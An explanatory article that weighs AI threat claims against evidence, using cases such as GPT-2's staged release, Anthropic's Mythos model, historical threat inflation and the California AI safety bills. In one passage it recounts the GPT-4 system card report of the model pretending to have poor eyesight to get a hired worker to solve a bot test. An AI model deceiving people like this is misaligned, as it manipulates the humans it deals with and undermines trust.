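# Exaggerated AI Threat Claims and How to Tell Them from Real Risk Reports

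## What counts as an exaggerated AI threat

An AI threat claim is exaggerated when it presents a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Most of the disputed claims concern cyberattacks, terrorism and biological weapons. The sources of such warnings include AI companies, politicians, campaigners and security software firms. These groups usually benefit when the public believes them, but some of their warnings are true, which makes the exaggerated ones hard to identify.

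In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It gave access to large technology firms and about 40 other organizations, at first on free credits and later for a fee, and did not plan to release the model to the public. Three days later, Small (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision.’* that critics saw all this as a marketing ploy. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not one of the partners, thought the security risks were credible. By June Anthropic had released a model of the same class to everyone, with added safeguards, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

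### Interest, belief and truth

The accusation that a threat claim is marketing conflates three questions: whether the speaker gains from the claim, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it is true. Anthropic did gain attention and later paying customers, but that doesn't show whether its staff believed what they wrote or whether the model could do what they described.

A warning can be true or false whether or not the speaker believes it or stands to gain from it. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, warned the Clinton and Bush administrations about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 11, 2001. He had an interest in being believed, because an official who runs a program gains budget and standing when superiors take its subject seriously. He also believed the warning, and it was true. In 2008, two men sued in a federal court in Hawaii to stop physicists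 from switching on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole and swallow the Earth. As far as anyone could tell, they were sincere and had nothing to sell, but the collider has been smashing protons together since 2009 without any such disaster.

A speaker's interest in a warning affects how much weight the warning deserves. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain danger is real, which is odds of one to four. The listener then hears a warning from a disinterested expert, who would give it in 80 percent of cases where such a danger is real and 10 percent of cases where it is not. The warning is eight times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds rise to eight to four, or a probability of about 67 percent. If the warning instead comes from a vendor who would give it in 90 percent of the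 real cases and 60 percent of the others, it is only one and a half times as likely if the danger is real, and the probability rises to about 27 percent. If the vendor would give the same warning regardless of the facts, the probability stays at 20 percent.

The figure does not fall in any of these cases. The vendor's warning would be evidence against the danger only if the vendor were more likely to warn when the danger was absent than when it was real, and self-interest alone gives no reason to expect that. Self-interest can therefore make a statement weaker evidence, or no evidence at all, but it cannot by itself make the statement evidence for the opposite.

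The discount for self-interest also applies only to the speaker's word. If a company reports a software flaw and the people who maintain the software confirm and fix it, the flaw was real no matter who profited from the report. Critics have interests too. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, which sells models that compete with Anthropic's, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. His word deserves a discount too, but neither his interest nor Anthropic's shows that their claims are false.

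A threat narrative is a public account of how AI does or could cause serious harm, told to persuade an audience. It may be true or false. Promotional framing means presenting a risk in a way that advances the speaker's product, funding or policy, whether or not the risk is real. Threat inflation means describing a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports. Promotional framing and threat inflation can occur separately, as when a company frames a real risk promotionally without exaggerating it, or a campaigner with nothing to sell greatly exaggerates a danger.

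Threat inflation is a term from the study of foreign policy. Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, take over a definition by the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall: an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, wanted something easier to apply, since any assessment of a threat involves some ambiguity and some ordinary caution. He gives four signs, any one of which is enough:

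- The claims go beyond anything that disinterested experts would find plausible.
- The speaker takes the worst case on one factual issue after another, even though the issues have little to do with each other. Honest analysis would be unlikely to come out that way every time.
- The speaker accepts weak evidence for the worst case and demands strong evidence against it.
- The argument is circular, as when officials inferred Saddam Hussein's weapons from his hostile intentions and his intentions from his weapons.

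All of these tests depend on the evidence available when someone makes a claim, not on how things turn out. In November 1990, American analysts judged that Iraq would probably have no nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 presidential inquiry. Anyone who had announced in 1990, without evidence, that Iraq was close to a bomb would have been inflating the threat, even though the claim was roughly right.

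### Five grades of evidence

To judge whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, a reader has to know what that evidence shows. Reports of AI misuse often fail to distinguish between five different findings. An invented case about a chatbot and the pumps of a town's water supply illustrates them.

1. The model answers a harmful request. A tester asks the chatbot how to take over the pumps and gets two pages of instructions. Whether the instructions work is another matter. The tester may not be able to tell, and fluent nonsense looks a lot like a plan.
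2. The model completes a task in a test. Researchers build a copy of the pump controller in a laboratory, and the chatbot breaks into it in six tries out of ten. This is a proof of concept, a demonstration by researchers that something can be done. The real plant may have staff watching the network and other defenses in front of the controller, and nobody may be trying to attack it.
3. Someone uses the model for harm. Police arrest a man and find weeks of conversation about the pumps on his laptop. It is tempting to conclude that the chatbot helped him. But everything useful in those conversations may also have been in the manufacturer's manual, and some of the advice may have set him back.
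4. The model helps people do better than they otherwise would. Volunteers with the chatbot break into the laboratory copy more often than volunteers with a search engine. That still does not get anyone to a dry town, because breaking in is one step of several, and the operators can run the pumps by hand.
5. Harm results. The pumps stop, and the town has no water for two days. Even now the chatbot may not be the reason, since the man may simply have guessed the password. Nor does one dry town show that the same method would work on a whole country.

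Evidence that the AI improved anyone's performance is the hardest of these to get, and people often assume the improvement without checking for it. Uplift is how much better a person does with the AI than with the best other means, such as a search engine. The comparison without the AI is called the baseline, and a careless choice of baseline can make almost any model look frightening. Suppose each group in the water experiment has 40 volunteers, and 12 succeed with the chatbot, 10 with a search engine, and 2 with neither. A reporter could truthfully write that the chatbot makes attackers six times as successful, but it helped only 2 more people out of 40 than the search engine did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

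People also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a test result because no harm has followed yet. Warnings are supposed to come before the harm. A water company that heard about the laboratory break-in should change its passwords right away, but it would have no grounds to tell the town that an attack was under way.

### Threat inflation before AI

In the late 1880s Thomas Edison's company sold direct current, and George Westinghouse's sold alternating current, which could travel much farther at high voltage. Edison and his allies told the public that alternating current was deadly. Harold Brown, an engineer who had help from Edison's laboratory, used it to electrocute dogs, calves and a horse in front of reporters. He then campaigned for New York to use it in the electric chair, which the state did in August 1890. Edison stood to gain from these warnings, and he also seems to have believed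 them.

Edison was partly right about the danger of high-voltage wires. Those strung over the streets killed people, including the lineman John Feeks, who died in the wires above Manhattan in October 1889. But Edison exaggerated when he wrote that burying the wires would only move the deaths into manholes and houses, and that he would like to prohibit alternating current altogether. New York forced the wires underground, engineers learned to insulate and ground them, and alternating current became the standard. In 1892 Edison's company merged into General Electric, which sold alternating current equipment.

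The warnings before the 2003 invasion of Iraq had far less truth in them. In October 2002, Bush said that Iraq "could decide on any given day" to give terrorists a biological or chemical weapon (Bush 2002, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Almost no evidence can refute a claim that something could happen, but the evidence available pointed the other way. Kaufmann recounts that, according to an intelligence estimate from the same month, Hussein was unlikely to start an unprovoked attack with such weapons. The story that a September 11 hijacker had met an Iraqi officer in Prague came from a single informant, whom Czech intelligence did not find credible. Brito and Watkins point to the phrase "weapons of mass destruction," which covers nuclear bombs, the graver but less likely danger, as well as chemical and biological weapons, which were more likely but far less destructive.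 A speaker using the phrase could make a threat seem as severe as a nuclear attack and as likely as a chemical or biological one.

The case of Iraq's aluminum tubes is a clear example of a bad inference. Most American intelligence agencies believed Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. According to the WMD Commission, the analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in centrifuges and effectively set aside the fact that they had the same size and material as the tubes in ordinary rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the analysts took this for a cover story, which left almost nothing that could count against their theory.

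After the United States invaded in March 2003, investigators searched Iraq and found no sign that it had tried to restart its nuclear program after 1991, no stockpiles of biological agents, and no substantial chemical stockpiles. The commission concluded that the main assessments "were all wrong". In 2006, more than 40 percent of Americans surveyed still thought Hussein had been personally involved in the September 11 attacks. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that fears generally tend to outlast the dangers that prompted them. It says threats are inflated because the costs of an expansive foreign policy are spread thinly over everyone, while the benefits go to a few groups, who then have a reason to keep promoting the threat.

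Whether the people who issued the warnings believed them is still in dispute. Kaufmann argues that top officials settled on the policy first and then picked intelligence that supported it. The WMD Commission, in its letter to the president, wrote that the analysts had told him what they believed and had been wrong. It found no political pressure on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the same agencies, with the same bad habits, had produced more cautious and more accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001, so those habits could hardly explain the sudden change in 2002. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* pointed to a footnote in which the commission said that its charter covered only pressure on analysts, and that policymakers' use of the intelligence was a separate issue. The two accounts are compatible, and the best reading is probably that the analysts were sincere and the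 officials were selective. People could find out that the weapons were not there without settling this dispute.

Warnings of catastrophic cyberattack grew louder through the same decade. In 2010 Senator Carl Levin said that cyberweapons could approach weapons of mass destruction in their effects. That year Clarke, who had been right about al-Qaeda, published *Cyber War* with Robert Knake. They described an attack that, within fifteen minutes, could derail trains, release chlorine gas and black out the country, killing several thousand Americans. Brito and Watkins, who accepted that the everyday risks from criminals and hostile states were real, looked for evidence behind such scenarios. Most of what they could verify concerned attacks that flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Clarke and Knake also blamed a computer worm for part of the 2003 blackout in the American Northeast,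 and hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil. Official investigators had found no malicious software behind the first, which began partly because overgrown trees touched power lines, and had traced the second to soot and dust on insulators. A *New York Times* reviewer dismissed doubts about the book because Clarke had been right before, but his record, though a reason to listen to him, was not evidence about power grids.

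A popular statistic at the time was that outsiders probed the Defense Department's computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compared this to trying doorknobs. Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a blog post, replied that a house whose doorknob rattles thousands of times a day is in a bad neighborhood. The post conceded that defense contractors were after the money, but said this did not make the problem unreal. It also argued that an enemy can deliberately cause any failure that can happen by accident, such as the 2003 grid failure. This is a fair argument that an attack is possible, but it does little to show how likely one is, which was the point in dispute. Brito and Watkins were more impressed by Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that had damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, because outsiders could take the code apart and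 see what it did. Even so, they counted it as one data point, which showed that such weapons were possible but not how likely anyone was to use them on a power grid.

In 2012 the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, was still warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Three years later hackers cut the power to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and in 2017 the NotPetya malware spread out of Ukraine and cost companies around the world about $10 billion. Western governments blamed Russia for both. Attacks on power grids had become real, but by the end of the 2010s no cyberattack had come near the thousands of deaths in Clarke and Knake's scenario. States and criminals had done nearly all of the serious damage, not the terrorists who featured in so many of the early warnings.

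## The case that warnings of danger are marketing

Many of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies that sell it. By contrast, most of the people who predicted cyberwar in the 2000s were officials, consultants and journalists warning about other people's weapons. It is odd for an industry to warn about its own product. Oil companies, for example, spent decades playing down the harm that theirs did. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport told the companies to stop this "doom trolling". A commenter on the post guessed that AI companies had the same goal as the oil companies, a higher stock price.

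The suspicion that warnings of danger work as marketing is older than ChatGPT. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition that Richard Seymour takes up in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel first applied the word to critics rather than companies. A critic who says that Facebook can control people's minds has accepted what Facebook tells its advertisers. The journalist Joseph Bernstein made a similar argument about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that many people blamed for Brexit and for Donald Trump's victory in 2016. According to Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, he argued that such alarm "supports Facebook's sales pitch". Advertisers would expect advertisements that can swing an election to sell products too.

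The best versions of the argument involve no accusation of lying. Seymour does not doubt that the researchers who warn of extinction are sincere. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, writes that their alarm is part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Proving that the researchers are sincere therefore doesn't refute either writer. But their argument then depends on how warnings affect customers, investors and lawmakers, and those effects are measurable.

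### Danger as a sign of power

A machine that could kill everyone must be very capable. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails". Technology columnist Brian Merchant, quoted in Techdirt, wrote that OpenAI did not have to worry about scaring customers away because it was selling "the fearsome power that your service promises".

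Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, compare the alarm over AI to a moral panic. In a typical moral panic, politicians and newspapers stir up fear of a group of outsiders. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that chief executives and investors are instead spreading fear of their own product, and that by announcing it could destroy civilization, these people certify its "immense power, inevitability, and, therefore, market value". They also think protesters help the companies by treating AI as one autonomous thing.

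Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make a similar complaint about politicians on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. After Senator Bernie Sanders held an event in 2026 on the existential threat of AI, Hanna objected that the panel dwelt on the dangers and "the all-importance of automation". In *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman" because it reduces being human to getting tasks done efficiently.

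A story about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows how a safety document can work as publicity. OpenAI reported in the model's system card, a document on its training and failures, that GPT-4 had pretended to have poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a test meant to keep bots out. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others retold this as a parable of machine cunning. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the card left out the prompts and interventions people had used to steer the model, and suggests that such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission exaggerated the threat by making the model look more independent than it was, but it doesn't show why OpenAI's staff left those details out.

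If warnings of danger work as marketing, people who read them should think AI is better at useful work, and some should buy it or invest in its makers. Hardly anyone has checked this, and no published experiment seems to have tested how a company's warning about its own product affects people's opinion of it.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). In one part of it, 97 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. After reading, people were more negative about AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Six other questions asked whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, and whether people would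 want it to. The combined answers to these six were about seven times as likely if the reading had no effect as if it had one. The questions purely about how good AI would be as a doctor or a teacher gave no clear result. This part of the experiment had no comparison group, and the articles were not company announcements, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a frightening text can turn people against AI without making them think it any better at a job.

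Evidence from the stock market is also limited. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 articles from *The Wall Street Journal* to test whether investors demand a different return from companies more exposed to news of particular AI risks. Of the risks tested, which included malicious use, only misinformation had a consistent effect. But the articles ran from 2016 to 2025, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded, so the study cannot show how much a company gains from issuing a warning.

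AI companies do not seem to use fear in their paid advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and reports themes including empowerment and efficiency. In a passage that Willison posted on his blog, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in August 2026 that some people had urged the company to run a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin". Amodei thought that this would not win back the public's trust, and that critics should attack AI companies for not yet delivering the benefits they had promised instead of attacking their messaging. That second opinion suits his own interests. Still, the commercials are some evidence against the view that fear sells AI to ordinary customers. Fear might work better on investors and governments, who have more use for a fearsomely powerful technology than ordinary customers do.

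### Scarcity and the case of GPT-2

People often want a product more when they can't have it, and being on a short list of approved users is flattering. This was part of the suspicion in 2026 when Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos. His own company, OpenAI, had set the precedent in 2019 by holding back GPT-2. If a company restricts a model to create scarcity, we would expect it to keep the restrictions after the feared harm has failed to appear, or to charge for access. Enough time has passed to check whether OpenAI did either with GPT-2.

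OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, and OpenAI had trained it on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, though getting a good sample took a few tries and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications", which it listed as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, spam and phishing.

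In the post, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It argued that holding back the full version would give people some time to discuss what such systems might do, promised to return to the subject in six months, and mentioned that it was hiring.

The press reported this as a story about AI research that was "too dangerous to release", a phrase that OpenAI's post does not contain. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* found another set of impressive results from OpenAI unsurprising, but the refusal to share them unusual. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post by the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a case for release because that side had received little thoughtful input.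 It did not claim to know whether release was right. On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered people who pointed out that society had survived Photoshop. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

OpenAI then released the model in four steps over nine months. It first listed the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected them to the figures below.

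| 2019 | Parameters | Access |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | Public |
| May | 355 million | Public, while selected partners could study the two larger versions |
| August | 774 million | Public |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | Public, with code |

*GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported in August that OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Cornell researchers had found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. That month, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained OpenAI's reasoning at length in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, still questioned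 in MIT Technology Review whether the decision had deserved so much fanfare.

The full model came out on November 5 (Synced, 2019). In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reported that readers had given its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version that was already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown, as a proof of concept, that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and anarchism. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" by extremists or anyone else, but it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

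A company seeking scarcity would not have handled GPT-2 as OpenAI did. OpenAI had no paid product based on the model, and it gave the whole model away once its partners had found little difference between the two largest versions. It did benefit from the attention, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in July 2019, but nobody has shown that the warning influenced the investment. GPT-3 is a better example for the critics. OpenAI never published that model and began selling access to it in 2020, giving both money and safety among its reasons.

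It is harder to say whether OpenAI's forecast was wrong, because OpenAI described what malicious people could do without saying how likely they were to do it. The 774-million-parameter version was public for more than two months and was almost as convincing as the full model, yet no wave of fake news resulted. OpenAI probably overestimated the near-term danger, though the quiet nine months do not prove that an immediate release would have been harmless. Holding the model back was still a sensible precaution. Outside researchers lost some months of access, but OpenAI could publish the model at any time and could not take it back afterwards.

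OpenAI has since come to a similar view. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), published with Altman as chief executive, it wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with more caution than the model's apparent power called for, as practice for a sudden leap in AI that it no longer expected. Three people who signed the 2019 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later founded Anthropic, so they had already been involved in holding back a model before Anthropic held back Mythos. Critics can take this as a sign that they had learned how well withholding a model works as marketing, while defenders can take it as a sign that they had always believed in the precaution.

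### The builder as guardian

Seymour asks why anyone would go on building a technology that they thought had a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. His answer is that the risk is the justification: if conscientious people do not build it, worse people will. The public then has to rely on the very companies that created the problem. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a related argument about investors. He calls the talk of machines that match or exceed people at every intellectual task "deep hype", meaning promises set so far in the future that nobody can check them now. Such talk, he argues, makes regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the rightful stewards of humanity's future. (Whether it also lets those companies write the rules is a question for the next section.)

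A company that wanted to pass for the only trustworthy guardian would presumably say it knew how to handle the danger. In September 2026 several people at Anthropic did the opposite. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, announced his resignation on X. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and did not resign, publicly backed him. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two more of the company's safety researchers supported Coxon's account, one calling it "broadly accurate".

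Coxon anticipated the objection, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replied that the risks could be real and the warnings could still be advertising, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering trillion-dollar stock market listings. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, doubted that the industry could be trusted to describe where its technology was heading. Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the industry had imposed. Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, wrote of a billionaire campaign to profit from panic, and passed on a report that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. That is a fair reason to discount what he knew about the company, but it does not apply to Hubinger, who runs one of its safety teams.

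The affair drew more than 100 million views within days, which made it look orchestrated to some people. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that part of the difference was due to an availability cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use that term for a process in which repeating a belief makes it seem more plausible, which leads people to repeat it more. A cascade can start almost by accident and can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence that Coxon was right or that anyone staged the affair.

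The political response is harder to explain as part of a sales plan, because a company about to sell shares has little use for a law that stops its work. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a member of the British Parliament had proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the technology. Critics could answer that the pause may never come while the impression of power remains. They could also read Hubinger's admission as a display of honesty, a quality people would want in a guardian. But the same critics would also see marketing in a company's claim that it had everything under control, and if both alarm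 and confidence count as marketing, neither is evidence for the theory.

### Whether distant catastrophe crowds out present harms

Many of these critics care more about the harms the public stops noticing than about the companies' sales. Marx thinks the environmental damage the companies do is the greater threat. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". On this view, public attention is limited, and discussing extinction leaves less of it for biased software, fake pornography or lost jobs.

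Researchers have tested only this part of the case directly on a large scale. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. All participants then rated various outcomes.

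People who read about extinction still worried about AI's immediate harms. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them. The only hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

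The same experiments give a little support to the idea that danger implies power. Extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the effect appeared in both experiments that used the scale. But participants rated how likely AI was to cause such harm or be capable of causing it, and someone can think AI is dangerous without trusting it to do ordinary work well.

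*Nature*'s complaint makes more sense applied to legislatures and foundations, which have limited time and money, than to survey respondents, who can worry about two things at once, but the evidence about institutions is much weaker. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can hide documented harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds gaps in the distraction argument. For example, investment in AI and fear of extinction did grow together, but it is simpler to attribute both to ChatGPT than to attribute the investment to the fear. The paper concedes that executives who fight regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract people from present harms.

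American politics in 2026 does not look like a case of crowding out. Majority opinion turned against data centers in February and March, well before Coxon's posts. In the first quarter alone, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had once welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it. By September, 77 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried that electricity rates would rise. Lichtenberg thinks this anger is part of why Coxon found an audience that earlier resigners had not. If he is right, worry about electricity bills helped a warning about extinction spread.

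## The case that AI threats serve political ends

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models because the technology could do great harm. Two years later he told another Senate committee that making companies get approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead over China. He cited a danger to support each position, first from AI itself and then from China's AI, though he may simply have changed his mind.

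Many officials, executives and campaigners besides Altman have cited AI threats to argue for or against regulation, and they may choose the danger to suit a policy they already want. One way to test this is to compare their warnings with the laws they lobbied for.

### How a rule can help the companies it binds

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. A firm can benefit even from a rule that costs it money, if the rule costs its rivals a larger share of their income. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $10 million a year. A company with $5 billion in sales would spend 0.2 percent of its sales on compliance, while a company with $20 million in sales would spend half and probably close. If the larger company then earns more than $10 million in profit from the smaller company's customers,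 it gains from the rule.

A company can hardly ask for a rule on the grounds that it would ruin a competitor. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then at the Federal Trade Commission, described how it might get the rule anyway. His example was the laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors were closed that day. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could please both while talking only about the Baptists' reasons.

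Yandle also pointed to the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which led the government to require scrubbers on new coal power plants. Scrubbers remove sulfur from smoke, and plants had to have them even if they burned low-sulfur coal from the western states. Environmentalists sincerely wanted cleaner air, and sulfur pollution was harmful. Producers of high-sulfur eastern coal wanted to keep their customers. Their influence showed in the form of the rule, because switching to cleaner coal would often have been a cheaper way to cut pollution.

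The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in June 2023, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives as the bootleggers. That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. These critics had their own interests. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, and Meta was giving its Llama models away, so rules against open models would have hurt it.

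The best-known version of the charge came two years later. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him as blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

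A week later, Amodei (2025) gave the company's formal reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that SB 53, the California bill Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The point about customers is only a partial answer, because startups that train their own models are competitors, and Anthropic could want few of those while wanting many that build products on Claude. The exemption is a better argument, provided the bill worked as Amodei described.

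### Who wanted SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature passed two bills on the most powerful AI models, a year apart. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both to prevent catastrophes such as biological weapons attacks or attacks on infrastructure.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covered | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with the heavier duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
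| Main duties | A safety protocol, a way to shut the model down, yearly outside audits and reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | A published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave hesitant support | Supported it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Warned the governor against rules that would drive startups away, without naming the bill |
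| Trade groups | Opposed it | Opposed it or demanded changes |
| Outcome | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it | Newsom signed it |

The response of large AI companies to SB 1047 doesn't fit well with the claim that they spread fear to get laws like it. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Amodei later spoke of "mixed feelings" in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have applied to his own AI company. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported it, some against their employer's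 position.

Venture capital firms and the startup incubator Y Combinator also opposed SB 1047, although it would have covered hardly any startups, since few could spend $100 million on training a model. Their more serious worry was that Meta might stop giving Llama away if a court could hold it responsible for what strangers did with it. Many small companies build on open models like Llama. Wiener narrowed the shutdown requirement in response to such concerns, but the concerns remained.

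Both sides also used frightening scenarios to show that the public agreed with them. The Center for AI Safety, which sponsored SB 1047, commissioned a poll that described AI shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons. It found 77 percent of Californians in favor of required safety testing. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had its pollsters describe small startups paying tens of millions of dollars in fines and companies leaving the state with their jobs. That poll found 28 percent in favor. The Chamber's question was more misleading because it omitted that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million.

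SB 53 was a much weaker bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists what Wiener gave up to win over opponents. He dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Amodei exaggerated slightly when he wrote that the bill applied only to the very largest companies. A smaller developer whose model passes the computing threshold still has to report serious incidents and publish a short document on each new model. But the document covers details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, and any developer able to train such a model could afford to produce it.

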